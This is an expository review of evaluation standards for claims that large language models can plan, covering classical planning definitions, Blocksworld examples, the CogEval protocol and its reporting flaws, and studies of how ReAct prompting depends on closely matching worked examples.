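# Evaluation standards for claims of emergent planning abilities in large language models

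## What does it mean to claim that a language model can plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly by building planners, which are programs that search possible action sequences until they find one that reaches the goal. A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it answers a question by producing one token after another. Around 2022, some researchers began to report that such models could also plan, while others ran tests and reported that they could not. They disagreed about the evidence, but they also meant different things by "plan". A model that writes a sensible list of steps for making breakfast has done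 much less than one that can solve planning problems in general.

### The parts of a planning task

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, give the standard definition. A classical planning task has six parts, ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f, c⟩:

- S is a finite set of states, each a full description of how things stand.
- s₀ is the state at the start.
- S_G is the set of states that count as reaching the goal.
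- A is the set of actions, of which only some are applicable in any given state.
- f is the transition function: f(a, s) is the state that follows when action a happens in state s.
- c gives each action a cost, which is never negative.

A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which the first is applicable in s₀, each later one is applicable in the state produced by the one before it, and the last leads to a state in S_G. A proposed plan therefore fails only if some action is not applicable in the state where it is taken, or if every action is applicable but the final state is not a goal state. Classical planning simplifies the problem by assuming that the initial state is certain, actions always have the same effect, and nothing is hidden. Other branches of planning deal with chance, actions that take time, and quantities such as fuel.

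Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in almost 59 million, so nobody writes out S as a list. Researchers instead use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and splits a task into two files. The domain file holds what all tasks of one kind share: the types of object, the predicates (statements that may be true or false, such as "block x is clear") and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, the statements it makes true or false. The problem file defines one instance of the domain by naming the objects, the start and the goal.

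### A three-block example

The most common domain in this debate is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the common version with four actions. When the hand is empty, it can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, provided the block is clear, meaning that nothing lies on top of it. When the hand holds a block, it can put the block down or stack it on another clear block.

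Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here are two answers a model might give.

| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put down C | put down C |
| 3 | pick up B | pick up A |
| 4 | stack B on C | stack A on B |
| 5 | pick up A | pick up B (not permitted: A is on B) |
| 6 | stack A on B | stack B on C |

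The invalid plan fails at step 5 because B is no longer clear. It reads just as well as the valid plan and contains the same six actions in the wrong order, so a reader who checks whether all the right steps appear will find them all.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made a mistake of this kind in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues. Block a stood on b, block d stood on c, and the goal was to have c on a. The model's plan was to unstack a from b, put down a, pick up c, and stack c on a. The third action is impossible because d is still on c. The prompt had included a solved problem with the same pattern of unstack, put down, pick up and stack. That pattern would have worked for the new problem if the model had removed d instead of a. The error looks like a template with the wrong block filled in, though one case is not enough to establish what caused it.

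### Any plan or the cheapest plan

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan. Optimal planning accepts only a plan with the lowest total cost, which means the fewest actions when all actions cost the same. The valid plan in the table is optimal because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A plan that first sets C on B and then moves it to the table would take eight actions but still be valid. Valmeekam and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 needlessly took a red block off a blue one and used six actions where four were enough. In a satisficing test, that answer counts as a full success.

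The two problems can differ greatly in difficulty. Katz and colleagues point out that optimal planning in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Finding a valid plan of any length is easy: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. This recipe involves no search, and it yields the valid plan listed in the table. A correct answer in Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence that a model can search for plans. Katz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about planning as a whole from domains with such shortcuts.

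### Prompts, temperature and runs

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. In a planning test, it usually contains the rules of the domain and one instance to solve. It may also contain exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the instance. Researchers call a prompt with no exemplars "zero-shot" and a prompt with one exemplar "one-shot".

At each point in its answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature 0 it should always take the most probable token, and at higher settings its answers vary more from one attempt to the next. A run is one complete attempt by one model at one instance under fixed settings, so it is a single sample of what the model does. Valmeekam and colleagues ran their instances once at temperature 0 and treated the output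 as deterministic. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) noted that OpenAI's models can vary somewhat even at 0, and they collected 30 answers for each condition from those models.

### Plausible, recalled and derived plans

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step against the rules. It shows whether the plan works, but not how the model produced it.

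A plan can resemble the way people describe an activity without being executable. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to plan household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. The largest models' plans could pass for human ones, but the simulator could execute only 18% of them on average. Some used words that the simulator did not accept, such as "open TV" for switching it on. A plan also fails there if it skips a step that people take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that many early claims confused plausible plans with executable ones. For example, a model can supply general knowledge about weddings as a "wedding plan", and a reader who never intends to carry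 it out step by step will not notice where the steps conflict.

A model can also produce a plan by recalling one from its training text, which may have contained the same instance, or a close relative, with its solution. The model then reproduces that solution with small changes. Such a plan can be valid, and it is good enough for a user who wants only that problem solved, but it gives no reason to expect success on an instance that has no such match. Kambhampati and colleagues call this kind of recall "approximate retrieval" and thought it likely explained most of the successes they had seen.

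To derive a plan, a model has to work from the stated rules, keeping track of what is true after each action and choosing actions whose preconditions hold. Researchers usually test for this by removing what the model could recall, either by creating new instances or by replacing the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. They can also look inside the network. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that models further trained on valid plans carried internal signals of whether an action was permitted, and that these signals could be present even when the models' output probabilities did not separate good actions from bad. Because these models were trained specifically on planning, the result does not carry over directly to general-purpose models.

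There is no sharp line between recall and derivation. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that, in their written reasoning on Blocksworld problems, Google's Gemini models often arrived at the strategy of putting every block on the table first. That strategy was presumably in their training text, but applying it correctly to a new arrangement of several hundred blocks still requires keeping accurate track of many block positions.

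### From one solved instance to a general ability

The weakest claim is that a model solved a particular planning problem. One run is enough to support it if the full prompt has been recorded and a validator has accepted the plan.

A paper that claims a model solves a domain needs to test it on many instances, chosen by a stated rule, and report their range of sizes and the share the model solved. Valmeekam and colleagues used Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used instances with up to 477. A high score on the small instances would be very weak evidence that a model could solve the large ones.

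To claim that a model can plan in general, researchers have to test it on many domains and say which sense of "general" they mean. In the narrowest sense, the ability extends to new instances of a familiar domain. In a wider sense, it extends to any domain that can be written in PDDL, as it does for conventional planners. In the widest sense, it covers everything people call planning. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of that broad kind and sorts them into seven groups, including household tasks, web navigation, trip scheduling and puzzles. Success in one group does not guarantee success in another. On the topological puzzles of *MindTopo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.80% on the planning tasks. It scored 81.87% on the easy ones, compared with 99.87% for people.

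Claims about emergence are of a different type because they concern where an ability came from, and they can be made about a narrow ability or a general one. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found two main uses of the word in research on language models: a surprising or sudden gain in accuracy as models or their training data grow, and a capacity that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. They would reserve the word for cases where good performance goes together with new and simpler internal representations, which test scores alone cannot establish.

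Emergence with scale usually means that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Critics reply that some of the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. A claim that planning emerges with scale requires evidence of the ability itself, as well as results on the same instances from models of several sizes, trained as similarly as possible. Successive generations of a commercial product don't meet this requirement, because their training changes along with their size. For example, Corrêa and colleagues found a large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and attributed it to GPT-5's specific training on problems that require reasoning.

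Emergence without training is harder to show, because the evidence lies in the training data. According to *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), proving it would require showing that nothing in the data could have been the basis for the model's answers. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models with undisclosed data, and the paper found no adequate method even for open models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also records a weaker sense, in which an ability is emergent if it develops implicitly while the model learns to predict text. Planning could be emergent in this sense even if the text contained thousands of worked planning problems, so "learned" would be a plainer word for it. Developers may also train models on planning deliberately. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 Blocksworld tasks with solutions from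 a conventional planner and used 70% of them to train a model. When a developer keeps its training data secret, a high Blocksworld score cannot show that planning arose without training on planning problems.

Finally, someone may claim that the model plans without outside help. Supporting this claim requires a record of everything that contributed to the run, including planners, code, validators, other models and people who pointed out errors. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld instances that GPT-4 had failed and had a validator, VAL, report its errors back to it for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. This result is useful to anyone building such a system, but it measures the model and the validator together. Huang and colleagues raised the executability of plans from 18% to 79% with several aids, including a second model that translated each phrase into a permitted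 action, but human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct. Repeated attempts also count as help if a validator picks out the successes. If attempts are independent and each is valid with probability p, the first valid plan takes 1/p attempts on average, so even a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would produce a valid plan after an average of a million attempts. Katz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how many attempts they allowed and what share of them passed.

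### How opinion has moved

Opinion has shifted twice since 2022, when Huang and colleagues reported that large models could break household tasks into sensible steps "without any further training". In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for only about 12% of instances on average across their domains, and Momennejad and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the idea that planning is a ready-made emergent ability. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues drew on such findings to argue that language models cannot plan by themselves, though they can propose ideas for other programs to check. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer and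 can write more when it is harder. Corrêa and colleagues, whose results now include models from 2026, report that the best of these solved more newly generated tasks than the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that models can produce valid plans and examines how close those plans are to optimal and how the models arrive at them.

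## What does a systematic test of planning look like?

To claim that a model can do more than solve a single problem, researchers have to decide which problems to test, how often to test them, and what to compare. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues at Microsoft published CogEval, a protocol for testing such claims about language models systematically. It provides rules for designing tests, with no fixed list of questions, and the team also meant it for other abilities, such as causal reasoning. They used it to test planning in eight models. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but the design is still a good guide to what a systematic test involves, and its flaws are instructive too.

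### Four rules borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have to infer an ability such as planning from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. CogEval adopts four of their rules for making this inference.

The first step is to name the ability. Momennejad and colleagues named planning and the "cognitive map" they think it depends on, an internal representation of how the parts of an environment connect. The psychologist Edward Tolman made the idea of a cognitive map famous in 1948 with experiments on rats. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it quickly found the shortest route once food appeared, so they had apparently learned the layout without any reward.

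Next, the researcher has to design tasks with construct validity, meaning that scores depend on the ability to plan and not on something else. The main threat is that a simpler method can also solve the task. For example, some Blocksworld problems can be solved by putting every block on the table first.

CogEval takes its tasks from experiments on people that were designed so that habit alone would not lead to the right choice. In the basic version, described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants see two sequences of three stimuli, and each sequence ends in a different reward. Later they see only the second half of each sequence, with a change. In "reward revaluation" the two rewards swap places. In "transition revaluation" the third stimuli swap places, and each keeps its reward. Participants then choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen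 since the change. Someone relying on habit would keep the old choice, and only someone who connects the two halves would switch. *Predictive representations* (2024) adds that comparing the two conditions separates planners from a third type of learner, which stores a forecast of the states that usually follow each starting point. That learner adapts when only the rewards change, because its forecast is still right, but it fails when the transitions change.

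The remaining rules are to use many tasks, collect many responses, and vary the conditions to check other explanations. For instance, a model might do well only because the rooms in a problem are numbered in order or because the layout contains no loops.

A planning test validated with people may not be valid when given to a language model as text. The human participants learned the environment from experience and had to remember it, whereas a model receives a full written description and can draw on any part of it when it answers. The main concern is therefore that the model could copy a route from the prompt, rather than that it could rely on habit, and the human experiments were not designed to rule out copying. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge this difference in how people and models learn the environment. They also acknowledge that they had no human scores on the written versions,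 so we can't tell how many errors came from confusing prompts.

### One prompt and its variations

In the simplest problem, the model reads about a lobby with two doors. One leads to room 1, then room 3, then room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. The other leads to room 2, then room 4, then room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The model has to say which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money. A follow-up message then changes part of the problem and repeats the question.

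| Version | What changes | Best first room |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 2 |
| Reward revaluation | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars; the one in room 6 still holds 50 | 1 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 |
| Shortcut | A new door in the lobby opens into room 7, which leads straight to room 6 | 7 |
| Detour | New rooms 7 and 8 lead from the lobby to room 6, and the usual door to the money is blocked | 7 |

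Transition revaluation requires the model to combine the most information. It has to connect two old facts, that room 1 leads to room 3 and that room 6 holds 50 dollars, with the new fact that room 3 leads to room 6.

In both revaluation versions of these prompts, the right answer is the room that was wrong before, so a model could score full marks by switching its answer whenever it reads about a change. A control version, in which something changes but the best choice stays the same, would detect this. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, which reports one of the human experiments behind CogEval, included such a control. In it, 24 people played a thief choosing which buildings to rob, and only some blocks of the game required them to change their choice. In CogEval, all the revaluation, shortcut and detour conditions require a new solution.

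Another problem with the shortcut question is that it asks which room leads to the most money, and room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars as room 7, by a longer route. If the graders accepted only room 7, they marked down a defensible answer.

### The design

Momennejad and colleagues built their problems on six graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The room problem uses the simplest graph, two parallel lines with seven points including the lobby. The others are a seven-point tree, a longer version of the parallel lines in which some moves have uncertain results, and three "community" graphs of 15, 16 and 21 points, in which the points form tightly linked clusters with few links between clusters. The same graph can describe different item domains, which are numbered rooms, places with no numerical order, and people and their social ties.

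There are 15 task conditions. In five, the model must find a route, either of a given length or to the best reward. Two change the rewards, two change the transitions, four offer shortcuts and two require detours. The team ran the problems at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. For each prompt and temperature, they collected 30 responses from OpenAI's three models, to which they had programming access, and one from each of the other models.

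A design like this supports a variation sweep, in which a researcher changes one feature at a time over a stated range and reports the result at every setting, because a single average over all the problems would hide the differences. To sweep over structure, the researcher moves from the tree to the 15-point graph but keeps the numbered rooms and the question the same. To sweep over wording, the researcher keeps the graph and replaces rooms with friendships. To sweep over condition, the researcher goes from the original question to a detour.

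### How the analysis separates the factors

With so many combinations, some scores will differ by luck. To find out which factors mattered, the team fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling the probability p of a correct answer. It works on the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and adds up a contribution from each factor:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + model + graph + domain + condition + temperature + interactions

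An interaction is an extra contribution for a particular combination, such as detours on the tree. The supplement by Momennejad and colleagues lists the fitted contributions. For GPT-4 finding routes among numbered rooms at temperature 0, they add up to 4.38 on the seven-point lines, 2.01 on the seven-point tree and 0.15 on the 15-point graph. Those sums correspond to success rates of about 99%, 88% and 54%. The lines and the tree both have seven points, so size cannot explain the drop from 99% to 88%.

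To measure how much each factor improved the fit, the team then added the factors in order and recorded how far the deviance fell each time. Deviance measures the gap between the observed scores and the scores the regression predicts. A factor with no real effect should reduce it by roughly its degrees of freedom, which for a single factor is the number of its levels minus one.

| Factor | Degrees of freedom | Fall in deviance |
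|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 2357.87 |
| Graph | 5 | 3431.53 |
| Domain | 2 | 458.74 |
| Temperature | 2 | 1.28 |
| Condition | 4 | 2080.04 |
| Graph and condition together | 20 | 1651.33 |
| Graph, domain and condition together | 44 | 1133.16 |

Temperature had no detectable effect (p = 0.53), but everything else in the table did (p < 0.001). The graph mattered more than the choice of model, so someone who tested GPT-4 on only one graph could have reached very different conclusions depending on which graph they chose. The large interactions make small tests even less reliable, because a condition that is easy on one graph may be hard on another.

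However, deviance is easy to overinterpret. Ten times as many answers with the same success rates would make it ten times as large. It also depends on the order in which the factors enter the model. Plain logistic regression also treats every answer as independent, but 30 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 may be nearly identical. The p-values are therefore too small, though drops in deviance in the thousands would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis.

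### Scores, and what else varied with the graphs

GPT-4's average score was 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.67 after a change in rewards, 0.60 after a change in transitions, and 0.21 on "policy revaluation", another change in rewards that calls for a new set of choices. Smaller models did worse on most tasks. LLaMA-13B, for example, scored 0.23 at one step and 0.04 at three. Some results are hard to explain as differences in ability, such as OpenAI's davinci-003 scoring 0.16 on two-step paths and 0.58 on three-step ones. The score table gives no chance level, and a guess would be right half the time in the room problem with two doors, so a score of 0.60 may mean very little.

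Momennejad and colleagues considered whether the larger graphs were too large for the models. They report worse performance on the seven-point tree than on the longer parallel lines, and worse performance on the 15-point community graph than on the 16-point one, which has more links between clusters. These comparisons are useful because they rule out size as the explanation, but prompt wording could also explain the results. The prompts for the small graphs spell out whole routes from start to finish, while the prompts for the community graphs list only which pairs of points connect, so structure and wording changed together. A cleaner test would describe the same small graph twice, once as complete routes and once as a shuffled list of links.

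A side experiment in the supplement comes closer to varying structure alone. Momennejad and colleagues took three clusters of five points and added links inside each, one at a time, until every point in a cluster was connected to every other. GPT-4 did poorly when links were sparse and better as they became denser. Higher temperature made its results worse here, although it had made no difference in the main experiment. But GPT-4 only had to sort the points into clusters, not find a route, so the experiment's construct validity for planning is doubtful.

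The team also added a short description of breadth-first search to GPT-4's prompt. This method explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, which guarantees a shortest path. With this advice, GPT-4 found more shortest paths within a cluster. When the goal was in the next cluster, the advice helped only slightly, and only at temperature 0.5.

### Does uneven success rule out planning?

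Momennejad and colleagues begin their case against emergent planning by comparing performance on different graphs. When the prompt laid out complete routes, a model could copy one and alter a step, but it often failed when it had to assemble a route from separate links, even though it could list those links correctly when asked. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans used connections that did not exist. Other plans looped or took several steps to reach a neighbouring room. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 runs at temperature 0 and in at most 10% of runs at higher temperatures, though the zero result does not prove that the true success rate is zero. The team inferred that the models did not understand the maps and that their successes on simple graphs may have come from memorised routes.

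This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could plan reliably on any small graph. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not plan at all, because performance falls with difficulty for every known planner, including people. Someone who can find a three-step route through an unfamiliar building but gets lost on a six-step one has a limited ability to plan.

Researchers use uneven performance as a clue to how people make decisions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares 130 people across revaluation conditions and simulates several learning algorithms on the same task. One of the algorithms plans with an explicit model of its environment but updates rewards faster than transitions, with learning rates of 0.9 and 0.3. It should therefore adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes, but that difference would not mean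 that it does not plan.

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) provides better evidence on GPT-4 by directly reusing the CogEval tasks. It took the 15-point community graph, which had been especially hard, and described it to GPT-4 as connections between pairs of rooms. With no worked examples, GPT-4 solved 75% of problems with a shortest path of two steps, 40% at three steps and 20% at four. Each length had 20 problems, so GPT-4 solved only four of the four-step problems. Longer routes seem to have counted as solutions, since the plans for four-step problems averaged 5.25 steps. This may be why the results look better than the earlier zero out of 30. Still, the prompts contained no complete routes for GPT-4 to copy, and the gradual decline fits a weak, unreliable planning ability better than pure copying.

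The invented connections are the strongest evidence against planning. A limited planner should run out of steps or take a longer route, but it has no reason to use connections that don't exist. However, Mondal and colleagues point out that models can often recognise such a move as impossible when asked about it separately. They built a system in which several copies of GPT-4 had different jobs, including one that checked each proposed move against the rules. It solved every two-step and three-step problem and 95% of the four-step ones, with no impossible moves. After a change in rewards, it solved only 48%, slightly below the 54% that GPT-4 reached alone with two worked examples. The system's scores depend on all its parts, but they suggest that GPT-4 had much of the knowledge it needed and failed to apply it consistently while writing a plan.

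The disagreement is then about what "can plan" should mean. GPT-4 failed if planning requires consistent use of the stated connections, but it probably passed on short routes if planning means doing better than copying or guessing would allow. The CogEval paper's wording became more careful over time. In the preprint's summary, Momennejad and colleagues stated that language models "do not have emergent planning capacities". The summary in the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, reports "poor performance" across eight models, which the data support. Neither version tests emergence with scale, because the models differed in training as well as size.

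### Weaknesses in the reporting

The NeurIPS paper is hard to check, which a protocol meant to raise standards should not be. Its abstract mentions eight models, the methods section mentions a comparison of ten, and the score table has nine columns under a caption that mentions ten models. One column is for Pythia-20B, which is missing from the list of models tested. The caption also explains a similarity score from the side experiment on clusters.

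The statistics have similar problems. The text gives 11 degrees of freedom for each main factor, but the table gives 7 for model, 5 for graph, 2 for domain and 4 for condition. The table is right, since eight models give seven degrees of freedom. For domain, the text reports a fall in deviance of 304.06, but the table reports 458.74. The supplement by Momennejad and colleagues also gives 304.06, along with other values that conflict with the main table: 7247.30 for graph, 1475.03 for condition and 689.36 for model. These values appear to be left over from an earlier analysis. In both sets, graph has the largest effect and temperature has none, but model falls from second in the main table to third in the supplement, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

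The second set of numbers in the score table are almost certainly standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores differ, though the table labels them standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. Scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. With 30 independent scores, the standard error could not exceed about 0.09, but the table gives 0.38 for GPT-4 on three-step paths. Reading these numbers as standard errors would make the averages seem far less certain than they are.

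Six graphs, three domains, 15 conditions and three temperatures would make 810 combinations per model if all of them existed. Momennejad and colleagues report that each combination was repeated between 1 and 30 times, with an average of 7.1, and that some combinations had too little data to fit. Comparisons among the OpenAI models therefore rest on much more evidence than comparisons with Claude or Bard. The main finding that scores varied widely with graph and condition still holds, but small differences between individual cells of the table cannot support any conclusion.

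### Newer models and partial successors

No published study appears to have rerun the full design on current models. Mondal and colleagues used GPT-4 and only one of the six graphs. Several later tests share parts of the approach. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) uses ten environments based on protocols from cognitive science. Models get a walkthrough of each environment and must then find a shortcut the walkthrough did not use, much as in Tolman's work. The environments are presented both as text and as images, so the test also varies wording and format.

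Prompt format still greatly affects results. In the maze tests of *SpatialBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes presented as a sequence of text tokens but 34% of those presented as a visual grid. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely until the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and then reached 78%. A researcher who tried only one version could have reported either that these models navigate mazes well or that they cannot.

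Some variations have little effect. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) had models explore maps using three strategies and then answer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored around 79% with all three, and scores varied more between models than between strategies. Reporting factors that make little difference lets later researchers test something else.

The gap between knowing the connections and using them also appears in models newer than GPT-4. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models above roughly ten billion parameters could infer relationships that the prompt left unstated, even between made-up names. This is evidence against a blanket claim that language models lack cognitive maps. Yet every model in *MindTopo* scored lower on planning tasks than on reasoning tasks about the same kinds of puzzle. The gap was modest for GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 49.80%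 on planning and 59.54% on reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning average was only 22% of its reasoning average.

Recent models also often fail on harder graphs. In *LLM-WikiRace*, a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3.1, the best performer, won only 29% of the hard games. But the model never receives the whole graph and has to know or guess where links lead, so it may lose because it plans poorly or because it lacks knowledge. CogEval's written maps avoid this ambiguity because the prompt contains all the necessary facts.

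## How much of the success comes from the worked examples in the prompt?

In CogEval, a model could sometimes copy a route from the prompt and change one step. Worked examples make copying even easier, because if one is similar enough to the question, the model can answer by changing a few names.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) give a clear case from Blocksworld in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. In the worked example, blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have A on C and B on A. The plan is to pick up A, stack it on C, pick up B and stack it on A. The question has the same starting position, but the goal is A on B and C on A, so it is the same problem with B and C swapped. GPT-4 repeated the example's plan and the sentences of its written reasoning with those two letters swapped. The plan is valid, and GPT-4 did have to find the right substitution, but finding it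 doesn't require any of the rules about which blocks may be moved.

A valid plan is weak evidence of planning ability when the prompt contains a closely matching worked example. To find out how much the examples contribute, researchers have to change them while keeping the questions the same.

### ReAct and its claim

The best-known test of this kind concerns ReAct, a prompting method introduced by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) for tasks in which a model acts step by step and sees the results. Normally the model chooses from a set A of actions that the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A text from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the prompt and can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

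One of their test environments was AlfWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The model reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to fridge 1". The six task types are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, heating one and putting it somewhere, cooling one and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The model can't see what is in a cupboard until it goes there and opens it, so it has to search as well as plan.

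Each prompt contained two solved games of the same task type as the test game, with thoughts such as "Now I find a lettuce (1). Next, I need to take it." Google's PaLM model solved 57% of 134 new games on average and 71% with the best prompt. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the examples, a baseline they call Act, PaLM solved 45% with the best prompt. They credited the thoughts with the improvement and described the method as generalising strongly to new instances, though they tested it only on task types already demonstrated in the prompt.

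Their own results already showed that the choice of worked examples mattered. They had three solved games for each task type and made six prompts by choosing two of the three and varying the order. With the same model, method and questions, success ranged from 48% to 71% across the six prompts.

### Changing the exemplars

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) kept the AlfWorld games but changed the worked examples in the prompt. They tested OpenAI's two GPT-3.5 models on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-Opus on 60 games, ten of each task type. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

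| Change to the exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning moved to the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo reasoning | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal location, plus pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
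| Shortest possible plans | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Six exemplars, one of each task type | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of two from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

When both examples in the prompt came from another task type, every model's success rate fell to single digits. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models had succeeded because the examples resembled the questions, and that the models were retrieving solutions from the prompt rather than reasoning.

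A single matched exemplar was enough for most of the models. Claude-Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo did no worse when only one of the two exemplars matched, and GPT-4 solved 10 games instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Only GPT-3.5-Instruct clearly got worse. Using six exemplars of different types also did little harm as long as one of them matched. Changing the goal location had little effect, so the models were not simply copying the exemplar's destination.

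### Missing commands and garbled words

The collapse in the last row has another possible cause. AlfWorld accepts only commands with exact wording, such as "clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1". The prompt did not list these commands, so the models had to learn the wording from the exemplars, and most of the swapped exemplars lacked a command that the question required.

| Question | Exemplars | Command missing from the exemplars |
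|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | put |
| Clean | Cool | clean |
| Heat | Put | heat |
| Cool | Put two | cool |
| Examine | Clean | use (the lamp) |
| Put two | Heat | none |

In five of the six pairings, then, the model lost both the template and the vocabulary. In one printed attempt, a model given exemplars about examining objects had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil and correctly wrote that it now had to put it on a shelf, but then it went from shelf to shelf without managing to do so. The missing command may have caused this failure, but the base prompt led to a similar one on the same task, so we can't tell from a single attempt.

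Two smaller experiments in the same paper are better evidence, because their exemplars contained every necessary command. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the task was to put two objects somewhere and the exemplars showed how to do this with one. On tasks that involved putting one object somewhere, its success rate fell from 18% to 0% when the exemplars showed how to heat the object first, although heating tasks include all the steps of the simpler task. These results suggest that the model depended on exemplars that closely matched the task, but they cover only one model.

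The synonym test has a more basic fault. Verma and colleagues replaced names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", and left the questions unchanged. Synonyms keep a name's meaning, unlike the obfuscated names used to test for recall, so a model that understands the exemplars should handle them. But the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the printed prompt, "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato", so the exemplar contains a command that does not exist and never shows the correct one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may therefore have little to do with synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude-Opus performed surprisingly well despite the garbled text.

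Readers can find such errors only when researchers print their full prompts. The appendix by Yao and colleagues also has an error, in a prompt that is supposed to have no thoughts but includes one about where to put the lettuce. If they used the prompt as printed, any effect of that thought was probably to help the baseline slightly.

### Does the reasoning text matter?

Verma and colleagues also tested whether ReAct's thoughts help because they alternate with actions, as its inventors claimed. When they gathered all the thoughts at the start of each worked example, the three OpenAI models improved by 17 to 20 percentage points. Claude-Opus solved 30 games instead of 34, a difference that chance could explain. So alternating thoughts with actions was not necessary for success, and it seems to have hindered the OpenAI models.

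The placebo prompts replaced each thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which contains no information about the task. The OpenAI models did about as well as with the original thoughts, or better in GPT-4's case, and the paper's summary states that the content of the reasoning has minimal influence. That does not hold for Claude-Opus, which fell from 56.6% to 30% both with the placebo and when the thoughts only explained why earlier actions had failed.

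The drop for Claude-Opus is probably too large to be due to chance. With 60 games, the 95% confidence intervals are about 44% to 69% for the base prompt and 18% to 42% for the placebo. The study's later published version gives a narrower placebo interval, 21% to 39%, which matches a sample of 100 games rather than 60.

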